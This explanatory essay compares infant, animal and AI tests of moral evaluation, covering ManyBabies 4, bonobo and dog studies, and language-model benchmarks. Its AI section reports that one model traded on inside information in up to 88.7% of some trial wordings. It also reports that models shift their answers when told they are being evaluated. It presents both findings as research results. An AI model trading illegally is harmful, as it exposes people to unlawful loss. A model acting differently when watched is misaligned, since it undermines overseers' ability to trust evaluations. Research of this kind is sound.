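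Six-month-olds may instead have no preference, as in ManyBabies 4. LMU's *Infants have no conception of morality* (2024), a news release from one of the universities that took part, presents this as evidence that the moral sense is not innate. The lack of a preference is good evidence against Hamlin's view that the capacity is already working by that age. But the babies only chose between two blocks from a single video, and a baby might have the capacity without showing it in that choice. Some unlearned behaviour is also present at some ages and absent at others. Newborns held upright make stepping movements, which usually fade within a few months, long before the child walks.

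A defender of the moral core could likewise argue that an interest in helping is present at five days, fades and later returns. This would reconcile the newborn study with ManyBabies 4, but there is no independent evidence for it, and it would make the theory very hard to refute. A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things, since the newborn study timed how long babies watched an event and ManyBabies 4 recorded which character they reached for.

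An unlearned capacity doesn't have to appear in infancy. If children everywhere began at around age two to care about how others are treated, whatever their upbringing, that would be as good a sign of an innate moral sense as a preference at six months. ManyBabies 4 included nobody older than ten and a half months, so its results can't rule out a capacity that appears later.

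## What do other animals do in the same test?

Researchers have tried the hill test on bonobos, macaques and dogs, and none of these species has clearly preferred the helper. If a species that makes no moral judgements did prefer the helper, babies could also prefer the helper without making moral judgements.

### Bonobos and the hinderer

Bonobos and chimpanzees are our closest living relatives. Tan, Ariely and Hare (2017), in *Bonobos respond prosocially toward members of other groups*, found that bonobos would help a stranger from another group to get food, even when the stranger made no obvious request. Surprisingly, given this generosity, Krupenye and Hare (2018) reported in *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help* that bonobos favoured the hinderer.

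Researchers showed cartoons of the hill story to 24 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. An experimenter then placed paper cut-outs of the helper and the hinderer on two equal pieces of apple and noted which one the animal reached for. The bonobo got the same food either way, so it couldn't learn that one cut-out brought more food. Over four trials each, the bonobos chose the hinderer 62.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.01). Eleven animals favoured the hinderer, two favoured the helper and the rest split evenly. When an inert circle replaced the climber, the bonobos chose the downward pusher in only 44 per cent of trials, so a liking for downward pushes can't explain the result.

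Only the adult bonobos, aged nine and over, reliably preferred the hinderer in the cartoons. The result was similar when human actors replaced the cartoons. One person dropped a stuffed toy, a second tried to return it and a third snatched it away. The 22 bonobos as a group did not reliably prefer the thief to the person who tried to help, but the 14 adults approached the thief 61 per cent of the time (p = 0.047).

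A third experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone could explain its result. Eighteen adults first chose four times between two actors who had not yet done anything, and whichever actor an animal approached more often then played the helper. After the theft, ten animals shifted towards the hinderer and three shifted away. An animal that approaches one actor three times out of four by luck will probably approach that actor less often the next time, and the design made that actor the helper. If all 18 animals had chosen at random throughout, about ten should have shifted towards the hinderer and about three away, as they did. Duke University's news release *Bonobos Prefer Jerks* (2018) presents the result as bonobos liking the mean people even more once they behaved badly.

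Krupenye and Hare suggest that the hinderer attracted bonobos because it looked dominant. It got its way at another's expense, and primates often support the stronger side in a fight. Wild bonobos even beg high-ranking individuals for food they could easily get themselves, perhaps to test how tolerant those individuals are. Duke University cites advantages such as better access to food and mates and less risk of bullying, but no moral motive.

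To test whether dominance explains bonobos' preference for hinderers, Krupenye and Hare showed 24 bonobos a cartoon in which one shape repeatedly pushed another out of a spot that both wanted. The bonobos chose the winner 60 per cent of the time (p = 0.008). They had no reliable preference when the two shapes made the same movements at different times, so that neither displaced the other. But 16 of the 24 split their choices evenly, and the researchers accept that dominance may explain only part of the preference.

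### Macaques and dogs

Tonkean macaques are tolerant monkeys that live in large mixed groups. Hirel, Meunier and colleagues showed the cartoons used with bonobos to twelve of them at a primate centre in France (*Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, 2025). Each macaque made four choices by pointing at one of two cut-outs, which covered identical banana chips. In all, they chose the helper 26 times and the hinderer 22 times. On the first choice, before food could have influenced them, six macaques chose each. When an inert circle replaced the climber, they chose the upward pusher 21 times and the downward pusher 27 times.

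The study tested so few macaques that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a preference as strong as the bonobos'. Even so, if macaques shared that preference, they would choose the hinderer as rarely as they did in only one or two such experiments out of a hundred (treating the 48 choices as independent). The two species therefore probably do respond differently to these cartoons, but the reason may have nothing to do with helping. The macaques looked at the screen only about 40 per cent of the time, and nobody measured how closely the bonobos watched. Hirel and colleagues add that the macaques may not have seen the shapes as agents, or may have cared more about the banana chips than about the cut-outs.

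*Do Dogs Prefer Helpers in an Infant-Based Social Evaluation Task?* (McAuliffe, Bogese and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 27 dogs at Yale watched a live show while their owners sat behind them with closed eyes. Hamlin was on the research team. Fifteen dogs went to the helper first, which is not significantly more than chance (p = 0.70). Twenty went to whichever shape was on their left, which would have made any preference for helpers harder to detect. The dogs did explore the hinderer for longer, but mainly when it was the yellow triangle, which they explored longer in general. The triangle was the hinderer for 16 of the 27 dogs because the researchers had planned the counterbalancing for a sample of 40.

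| Species | Subjects | Chose the helper | Chose the upward pusher when the climber was inert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobos | 24 | 38% | 56% |
| Tonkean macaques | 12 | 54% | 44% |
| Dogs | 27 | 56% | Not tested |
| Human infants (ManyBabies 4) | 302 with a climber, 265 without | 49% | 56% |

*The bonobo and macaque figures are shares of all choices, since each animal chose four times.*

Only the bonobos' choices differ reliably from an even split. Before ManyBabies 4, Krupenye and Hare compared them with infants who had overwhelmingly preferred the helper. They suggested that a preference for helpers may have evolved in humans after our ancestors separated from those of other apes, and may help to explain why people cooperate so widely. The bonobo result still needs explaining, but this test no longer shows that infants prefer the helper.

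Other experiments with dogs used people and food, and their results are hard to interpret. In one, dogs preferred a person who had fed a beggar to one who had refused, but follow-up studies suggested that the dogs were going to the place where the food had been. In another, dogs preferred whoever "shared" food even when the recipient was a box. This is like babies preferring the upward pusher even when it pushes an inert disc, and it suggests that the dogs were tracking food rather than kindness.

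The best evidence that dogs judge people by how they treat others comes from a study in which the dogs' owners asked for help with a jar. The dogs later avoided a person who had refused to help, but didn't favour a helper over someone who did nothing. McAuliffe and colleagues caution that the dogs showed no aversion on the first trial, and that between trials they received food from the person they chose. *Impact of the Dog–Human Bond on Canine Social Evaluation* reports that a dog's attachment to its human predicts whether it prefers prosocial people. If so, laboratories may get different results partly because they recruit different dogs.

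### Chimpanzees and students

Earlier studies found that chimpanzees favoured generous people over selfish ones. But according to *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring*, most of these experiments let the chimpanzees deal with the people directly first, so the apes may have been acting on their own experience.

In *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using film clips of strangers. Four chimpanzees at Basel Zoo and 16 Swiss students each watched 200 five-second clips in which one individual did something to another, such as grooming it or hitting it with a stick. The actors were humans, apes or other animals. When the clip froze on its last frame, the viewer touched one of the two individuals. Thirty other people rated how much each action benefited the recipient,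 from 1 to 6.

Viewers touched an individual more often the kinder its action was, but the effect was small, at about 2.7 percentage points for each point on the kindness scale. Brocard and colleagues found no difference between the species and concluded that chimpanzees and humans perceive kindness in similar ways but act on it differently. However, their estimate of the gap between chimpanzees and students ranges from 16 percentage points in one direction to 11 in the other, so the species difference could be about as large as the effect of moving from the least kind clips to the kindest.

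The viewers chose between a doer and a receiver, not between a helper and a hinderer, so someone who touched the receiver after an attack was choosing the victim, as Kanakogi's ten-month-olds did. Viewers also tended to touch whichever individual moved more. The students presumably had moral views about hitting someone with a stick, yet they showed no strong preference for kind doers over unkind ones. A weak response in this task is therefore poor evidence that a chimpanzee lacks such views.

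### Chicks that have never met another chicken

Chicks can walk soon after hatching, so researchers can test them before they have any social experience. De Roni, Geraci and colleagues (2023) hatched chicks in the dark and then showed them a 90-minute animation of two coloured squares (*Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions*). In one version, one square kept hitting the other, which approached without hitting back. In the control, the squares hit each other equally often. The researchers then measured how long each chick spent beside each square.

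The researchers had planned for 200 chicks and registered their analysis in advance, which makes this one of the more careful studies in the field. They tested 421 chicks but had to exclude 207, nearly all because the chick never left its starting corner. In the planned analysis, the remaining 214 showed no preference for the victim over the aggressor.

An unplanned analysis did find that chicks preferred the victim, but only when it appeared on the right of the screen. They spent 62 per cent of their choosing time beside it there, compared with 46 per cent when it appeared on the left. De Roni and colleagues suggest that the left half of a chick's brain, which handles what the right eye sees, is better at telling familiar individuals apart. That is plausible, but they looked for the effect only after the planned test had failed, and chicks in both groups tended to go right anyway. Until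 somebody repeats the result, it is only a hint that chicks avoid aggressors.

Chicks and bonobos may have opposite preferences. De Roni and colleagues cite an experiment in which adult chickens preferred to approach a low-ranking bird rather than a high-ranking one. This difference may arise because chickens do best to avoid birds that might peck them, while bonobos gain from having powerful allies.

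Smithsonian Magazine's *From birth chicks move towards objects moving up* describes an experiment in which chicks with no visual experience were quicker to approach a ball that seemed to rise against gravity than one that didn't, and explored it for longer. In the hill test, a chick with this bias might favour the helper simply because the climber went up. The inert-disc control would probably reveal this, and babies in that control have shown no reliable preference for upward pushes. The squares in De Roni's animation met on level ground, which avoids the problem.

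### What an animal's choice can show

No animal has yet preferred the helper in the hill test, but some show a similar preference in the wild. McAuliffe and colleagues describe reef fish that visit smaller fish to be cleaned. The visitors watch the cleaners work on others and approach the ones that cooperate. Few people would credit a fish with moral judgement, so a bystander can evidently prefer those who treat others well without judging them morally. The visitor also has an obvious reason to care how a cleaner behaves, because it will be cleaned next.

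Fish choose cooperative partners out of self-interest, so a preference for helpers isn't enough to show that babies have a moral sense. Babies may have a different motive, though, since two species can behave alike for different reasons.

Bonobos preferred the hinderer when there was a climber but not when there was only an inert circle, so they must have registered something about how one figure treated another. That information doesn't determine which figure to like. Bonobos apparently used it to find a strong ally, and a baby could use it to find a kind one. Partner choice is the leading explanation for the bonobos' preference and one of several explanations for infants' preferences.

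All these inferences assume that the animals lack moral judgement, which no experiment has shown. If the Yale dogs had chosen the helper, one person could have concluded that the test doesn't measure morality, and another that dogs are moral. Which conclusion is right depends on what an animal needs to count as moral.

### Moral subjects and moral agents

*¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* ("Can animals be moral?"; Rowlands, 2012) begins with an elephant that researchers call Grace. When Eleanor, the matriarch of another family, collapsed, Grace helped her up, tried to get her to walk, and stayed with her for an hour after she fell again. If Grace were human, we would say that she felt compassion.

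Philosophers usually distinguish moral patients, whose interests deserve consideration, from moral agents, who are responsible for what they do and so can be praised or blamed. Rowlands adds the *moral subject*, a creature that sometimes acts for moral reasons. An adult human is all three. Rowlands argues that Grace could be a patient and a subject without being an agent. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, Rowlands dismisses the medieval practice of putting animals on trial as silly.

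The argument depends on separating what motivates someone from whether they deserve credit for it. Rowlands imagines being hypnotised to want to mop the floor whenever someone says "Rosebud". The desire is a real motive, but nobody would praise him for mopping. Philosophers in Kant's tradition reply that moral motives are different, because a motive is moral only if whoever has it can reflect on whether to act on it. Rowlands thinks a creature can act on a moral motive without being able to examine it.

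On this account, a feeling is moral because of what would have to be true for it to be appropriate. If Smith is indignant because Jones snubbed him, his indignation is misplaced unless Jones was wrong to do so. Smith doesn't need to put this into words. Likewise, Grace's distress is appropriate only if Eleanor's suffering is bad, whether or not an elephant can have that thought.

If bonobos like the hinderer for being powerful, their liking is appropriate as long as the hinderer is powerful, and no moral claim has to be true. A baby's liking for the helper could likewise be appropriate if the helper would make a good friend, or it could be appropriate only if the helper acted well. The hill test can't distinguish these two kinds of liking, because in both cases the baby would reach for the helper.

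The experiment with green beans and crackers makes the moral version harder to defend. Infants liked the dog that harmed a rabbit whose tastes differed from their own, and if that liking was moral, it was badly misplaced. A misplaced feeling can still be moral, as Smith's might be. But Rowlands's fuller definition, which Delon (2024) sets out in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, also requires a reliable mechanism that responds to what makes a situation good or bad. The infants' liking doesn't seem to come from such a mechanism, because it reverses depending on which snack the rabbit prefers.

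A more basic problem with reaching is that a baby who touches a wooden block does nothing for the climber, so even a sympathetic baby isn't acting on that sympathy. Eighteen-month-olds who hand a stranger a dropped marker, or show concern for a woman whose picture someone has torn, are much closer to Grace, who was trying to help Eleanor. They have a fair claim to be moral subjects, though a wish to join in could still explain some of the helping. The evidence is too thin to say whether a six-month-old in the hill test is a moral subject.

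Delon doubts that the middle category is stable. On one influential theory of responsibility, people are responsible for an act when it expresses good will, ill will or indifference towards others. If Grace acts out of real concern, she meets that condition and is therefore an agent. If we deny this because she doesn't understand what she is doing, it becomes less clear that she was acting for moral reasons. The same dilemma arises for a toddler.

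Rowlands's best case for the category involves children. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a two-year-old, and Rowlands says that their motives were evil even if they were too young to be responsible. Delon replies that a court did convict them, and that adults judge children's motives partly to raise them into responsible people. That purpose gives us a reason to call a toddler's act kind or cruel before the toddler can be responsible for it, but it doesn't show what motivated the toddler.

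Moral agency could be treated as a matter of degree. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues that it is gradual, has several parts, and can exist without responsibility. Cabezas (2026), in *Are Children Moral Agents?*, argues that children already meet the conditions for agency. That is easier to believe of a four-year-old, who can say why hitting is wrong, than of a baby. If agency is gradual, researchers could ask which abilities a child of a given age has, such as concern for someone in distress, control over an impulse, or a grasp of why an act was wrong. They would not have to find the age at which a child goes from subject to agent.

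## What can such tests show about an artificial agent?

A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Unlike a baby or a bonobo, it can give sensible reasons why hitting is wrong. But it learned to give those reasons from text people wrote, and its developers usually train it further to give answers that people approve of. Its explanation could accurately describe its own reasons, or it could just be what people tend to write in reply to such a question.

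A model's words and choices can also disagree. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested several models on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. One model, Aya-23, judged this permissible in 2.8 per cent of its answers, but when it had to choose, it diverted the trolley 30.4 per cent of the time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes models that agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. So although these systems can talk, observers still have to infer their motives from behaviour, as they do with infants, and it is less certain that the systems have motives at all.

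### Helping across a desert

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tested artificial agents that use no words. Inspired by experiments in which toddlers leave a toy to help an adult, they built a small simulated world in which one agent could help another and they could increase how much the helper had to give up.

In this world, red and yellow fruit grow on trees and shrubs. A tall agent can pick fruit from both and digest either colour, but can't tell the colours apart. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can reach only the shrubs, where 30 per cent of its attempts succeed. It can't tell trees from shrubs, so it also tries for fruit it can never reach. The tall agent's only way to find out what the short one needs is to watch which fruit it tries to pick. The researchers counted an act of help each time the short agent failed to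 pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

The red fruit is at one end of the world and the yellow fruit at the other, with a desert in between, so that helping requires a sacrifice. Nothing grows in the desert, so the tall agent can't eat while it crosses. The wider the desert, the more it gives up by helping.

Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to repeat those that earn reward. The short agent earned reward only for eating yellow fruit. The tall agent earned reward for eating any fruit, minus a penalty for getting ahead of its partner:

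reward = *r* − *β* × max(*T* − *S*, 0)

Here *r* is what the tall agent earns by eating at that moment, *T* and *S* are running totals of what the tall and short agents have recently earned, and *β* sets how much the gap matters. If the tall agent is four points ahead, it loses three points at every step when *β* is 0.75 and one point when *β* is 0.25. If the short agent is ahead, there is no penalty.

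Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with *β* at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All three therefore had some regard for their partner, and there was no purely selfish agent for comparison. During training the desert's size varied from 0 to 15. The researchers then froze the agents' networks and tested them on even-numbered sizes up to 20, so every desert in the test was new to them.

The agent with *β* at 0.75 consistently helped more than the one at 0.5 as the desert grew. The agent at 0.25 stopped helping once it took more effort.

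### Devotion or habit?

Researchers who study infants never know the motive they are trying to detect. Mao and colleagues knew how their three agents differed because they had set the difference themselves, and ranking the agents by how much they helped as the cost rose gave the right order. This is some evidence that the measure works, but it is limited because they trained only one agent at each value of *β*, and two agents with the same value might also have differed.

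The formula also makes the "cost" of helping depend on an agent's *β*. The penalty depends on the gap between the agents, and the tall agent can close the gap by eating less as well as by feeding its partner. Going without food in the desert is therefore a smaller loss to an agent with a high *β* than to one with a low *β*, which may partly explain why the agent that helped most persisted. The same is true of a person who feels uncomfortable about having more than others, so this doesn't make the help any less genuine.

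A more serious problem is that habits persist too, so persistence can suggest either commitment or thoughtlessness. Mao and colleagues imagine someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the charity sends the date to work elsewhere, this person loses interest, while a volunteer who cares about the work carries on. But a volunteer who never changes any routine would also carry on. Psychologists who study animals treat persistence as a sign of habit, because an animal acting for a purpose stops when the result loses its value.

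To solve this, Mao and colleagues propose also measuring a behaviour that has no moral significance. One agent counts as acting more morally than another if it is less sensitive to the cost of helping but still adjusts sensibly when the morally neutral behaviour becomes costly. They did not run this second test, and they write that they "cannot conclude anything yet" about their agents' moral cognition. They also doubt that the agents would behave differently if the short agent were gone. If the tall agent still carried fruit across the desert in that case, habit would be the obvious explanation.

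An agent could pass both tests without caring about its partner. Suppose researchers rewarded an agent just for dropping yellow fruit. It would cross wide deserts to do so, and it might weigh effort sensibly in everything else it did. As with toddlers, willingness to make sacrifices is evidence against self-interest, but not against a liking for the act itself.

### Looking for a like-for-like measure

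Mao and colleagues wanted a measure they could apply equally to people and programs. This is difficult because people usually judge an act by the intention behind it. A baby's intentions are hidden, but few people doubt that a baby wants things. An artificial agent may have nothing that corresponds to an intention, so behaviour that reveals a motive in a toddler might not reveal one in a program.

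The tall agent's *β* affected it only during training. In the test, the agent's behaviour no longer depended on any reward, so *β* was more like a person's upbringing than their current motives. If the agent had a motive in the test, it was somewhere in the network that training had produced, and nobody looked for it there.

Mao and colleagues propose comparing only behaviour, whatever produces it. This allows a like-for-like comparison, but a person and a program could then get the same score for quite different reasons.

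The effort of helping also needs a common unit, since crossing a simulated desert can't be compared directly with walking across a playroom. Research on animals suggests a method. Experimenters make an animal work harder and harder for a reward, for example by requiring 2 responses, then 4, 8 and 16, and record when it gives up. They could measure how hard a subject will work to help another and how hard it will work for its own reward, then compare the two. An agent that would cross as much desert to feed its partner as to feed itself could then be compared with a toddler who would work as hard to get someone else's toy as its own.

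### Performance and competence

Researchers who study language models have largely replaced the question of intention with one that is easier to test, namely whether a model responds to morally relevant considerations and ignores irrelevant ones. Julia Haas, who worked on the fruit experiment, and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap for such tests in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, they distinguish moral performance, or giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers based on morally relevant considerations.

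The roadmap explains why good answers are weak evidence of competence. Models' training data already includes the moral questions that experts devised for people, along with commentary on the answers. Small changes in a question's wording can also reverse a model's answer. Tests should therefore use unfamiliar cases and vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Norms also vary between cultures, so a test may have no single correct answer.

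Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, doesn't believe current models have moral competence but thinks future ones might. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also considers a stronger sense of moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A model could respond perfectly to every relevant consideration and still lack competence in that sense. The disagreement over infants is similar, since a strict definition of morality can exclude them whatever the experiments find.

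### Same dilemma, different wording

Infant researchers have to counterbalance shape and colour across babies, but researchers testing a language model can put every version of a question to the same system and see directly whether an irrelevant feature changes the answer.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another program rewrote each story in eleven ways while keeping the conflict the same, and two reviewers who checked 100 rewritten stories agreed that it had done so. Four models then judged who was to blame. In a separate test, the researchers left the stories alone and changed how they asked for the judgement.

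| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that favours or criticises the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view from which the story is told | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to a separate message | 22.5% |
| The model gives free advice instead of choosing a verdict | 55.0% |

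Trivial edits had no more effect than asking again. Changing the point of view had a large effect, but point of view may be partly relevant, because a sensible listener allows for people telling stories in their own favour. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when they had to choose a verdict and in 9.2 per cent when they gave free-form advice (last row). This difference also has an innocent explanation, since friends who give advice often avoid assigning blame too. It is harder to excuse a verdict that depends on where the instructions appear.

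Models changed their verdicts most often in difficult cases. When a model had blamed nobody, rewriting the story changed its verdict 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent when it had blamed only the other person. People probably waver over the same cases, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't give them the rewritten stories, so we don't know how much steadier a human judge would be.

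### Which wrong is worse?

A model that weighs moral considerations should at least be able to rank them. If it treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than irreverence, it should treat cruelty as worse than irreverence. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this property, called transitivity, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two violations was worse, covering seven moral principles. Each model went through six sets of violations of decreasing severity, once with each pair in the original order and once with the order reversed, for a total of 60 sets of choices.

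In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Wasson and colleagues regard this as weak, but the choices have far more structure than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set in 400 would fit a single ranking.

But the structure may not be moral. Reversing the order of the pairs changed the ranking, or changed which choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the reversal and second from last after it. A model that tended to pick whichever violation came first could also produce a perfect ranking if the pairs always followed the same sequence, and its ranking would reverse when the researchers reversed the pairs.

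The usual precaution is to average over both orders, as *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) does. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people have. But for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings the model had actually produced. Counterbalancing is still the right way to find out whether babies as a group prefer helpers, but the average may not describe any individual baby.

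Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model before it had done any reasoning. A model that reasons first might give steadier answers, though in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts.

### Steady where it should be, sensitive where it should be

An agent acting from a fixed habit would pass any test that changes only irrelevant details, so Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) also varied relevant ones in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They put nine models in charge of simulated tasks and gave each 10,500 trials. In one task, a customer support model had instructions to offer upgrades, but a confused elderly customer had already turned one down because of her budget. In another, an engineer asked the model to intervene in a developing chemical leak,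 but its instructions required a manager's approval.

Each task had five wordings and five levels of stakes. Libert and colleagues scored the models on four properties:

- **Stability:** the choice should not depend on the wording.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the choice may stay the same or shift in one direction, but should not go back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** the model should not choose as if by tossing a coin. If it acts with probability *p*, the score is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 at 50 per cent and 0.64 at 90 per cent.
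- **Pareto viability:** when everyone involved wants the same option and the rules allow it, the model should take it.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

No model did well throughout. Rewording a task without changing any relevant fact shifted how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. The models did respond to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer 96 per cent of the time when it cost almost nothing, and 2 per cent of the time when it would take up to half her monthly pension.

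These scores also make it hard to tell principle from rigidity. In the third task, a customer of a financial company asked what it did with personal data, and the model had been told to send a link instead of answering if possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered, and Kimi K2.6 usually sent the link. Both scored about 0.8 because the test rewards consistency, whichever option the model chooses. Claude seemed committed to openness, but it sometimes went on answering when this no longer served that purpose. It did so even after the legal team had said that its documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

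In the chemical task, several models scored close to 1 by doing what the engineer asked, whether the leak was contained or threatened a nearby school. They stopped when the researchers made it clear that nobody needed to intervene, so their behavior was not a blind habit, but it could as easily be obedience as concern about the leak.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different task in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without irrelevant stories, details or earlier conversations. The extra material often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. On a measure of similarity in meaning, a model's two lists for the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, compared with about 0.61 for lists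 from unrelated cases. That comparison is a weak test, and Kilov and colleagues point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would also pass.

Their result doesn't contradict the others, because a model can identify the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently. Similarly, a baby may tell helping from hindering without preferring either.

Models can also fail to change their judgments when the meaning of a scenario changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), researchers slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios in ways that changed their meaning. One scenario described someone who paid off debts before buying things for themselves. When the person instead paid them off before buying food for their children, people's average rating of the behaviour fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, barely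 changed (3.7 to 3.81). The babies who distinguished deliberate from accidental harm had also responded differently to events that looked similar but differed in meaning.

### Why a model is not like an infant

*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, an early language model from Google, on a series of tasks from developmental psychology. LaMDA did well on social and moral understanding, and the researchers suggested that the core of these abilities might be learnable through language. But language models, unlike infants, have probably read about the experiments on helpers and hinderers, so they could give the right answers without having these abilities.

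A test by Libert and colleagues shows how hard it is to exclude this. They used a published scenario in which a model managing investments can trade illegally on inside information. Three of the seven models never did so in 27,000 reworded trials, while a fourth did so in 0 to 88.7 per cent of trials, depending on the wording. The three could have a robust objection to insider trading, or developers could have trained them to refuse this well-known scenario. Every rewording kept the same plot, so the results fit both explanations. For their main study, Libert and colleagues wrote new scenarios, and Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also used unpublished cases. New cases avoid the problem only until someone publishes them and they enter the next model's training data.

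A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, and found that the bias fell greatly when a note said the prompt was part of an evaluation. Without the note, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers could see only summaries of some models' reasoning, which might leave out such a suspicion. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) raised a concern about "performed ethics" and retested four systems after announcing that an evaluation was under way. These comparisons resemble the experiments on whether toddlers help when nobody can see them, though it is much easier to convince a toddler that nobody is watching.

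Training by reward also makes such tests harder to interpret. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce the kind those people prefer. An answer that only looks right is rewarded as much as one that is right for the right reason. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mainly check whether a model's judgements match people's. Since the training rewarded something close to agreement with people, a high score shows that the training worked but reveals little about why the model answers as it does.

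Children also get praise for being good, but an experimenter can withhold it and see whether a toddler still helps. We learn nothing by withholding reward from a model during a test, because the effects of past reward remain in its network.

### What is easier with machines

Researchers get one reach from each baby, but they can give a model the same test thousands of times, starting afresh each time so that one wording can't affect its response to the next. Libert and colleagues collected 10,500 answers from each model, about twenty times as many choices as ManyBabies 4 collected in total. Each model's answers describe one individual very precisely, but they don't show what other models would do, and new versions appear so often that the model tested may soon be out of use.

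Researchers can also control what an artificial agent learns from. Nobody could raise a child without ever letting it see help, but developers could leave every published dilemma out of a model's training data and see whether it still gives good answers. Researchers could also use the fruit world to check the tests themselves. They could train some agents to care about the gap between themselves and their partner, reward others only for dropping yellow fruit, and train a third group in a world where helping never required a sacrifice, so that it became a habit. If a test of moral motivation couldn't distinguish these agents, its results for toddlers or language models would not deserve much trust.

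Finally, researchers can examine a model's internal workings, although Mao and colleagues caution that a network's decisions are difficult to interpret even with full access to it. A model whose choices change with the wording may have a consistent policy that the wording disturbs, or it may have no policy apart from its responses to particular words. Libert and colleagues leave this question open, and inspection might help answer it. If researchers found the same internal representation of the harm in every version of the chemical leak scenario, including those in which the model chose differently, that would favour the first explanation. If each wording produced something different inside the network, there would be no stable concern for a test to detect.
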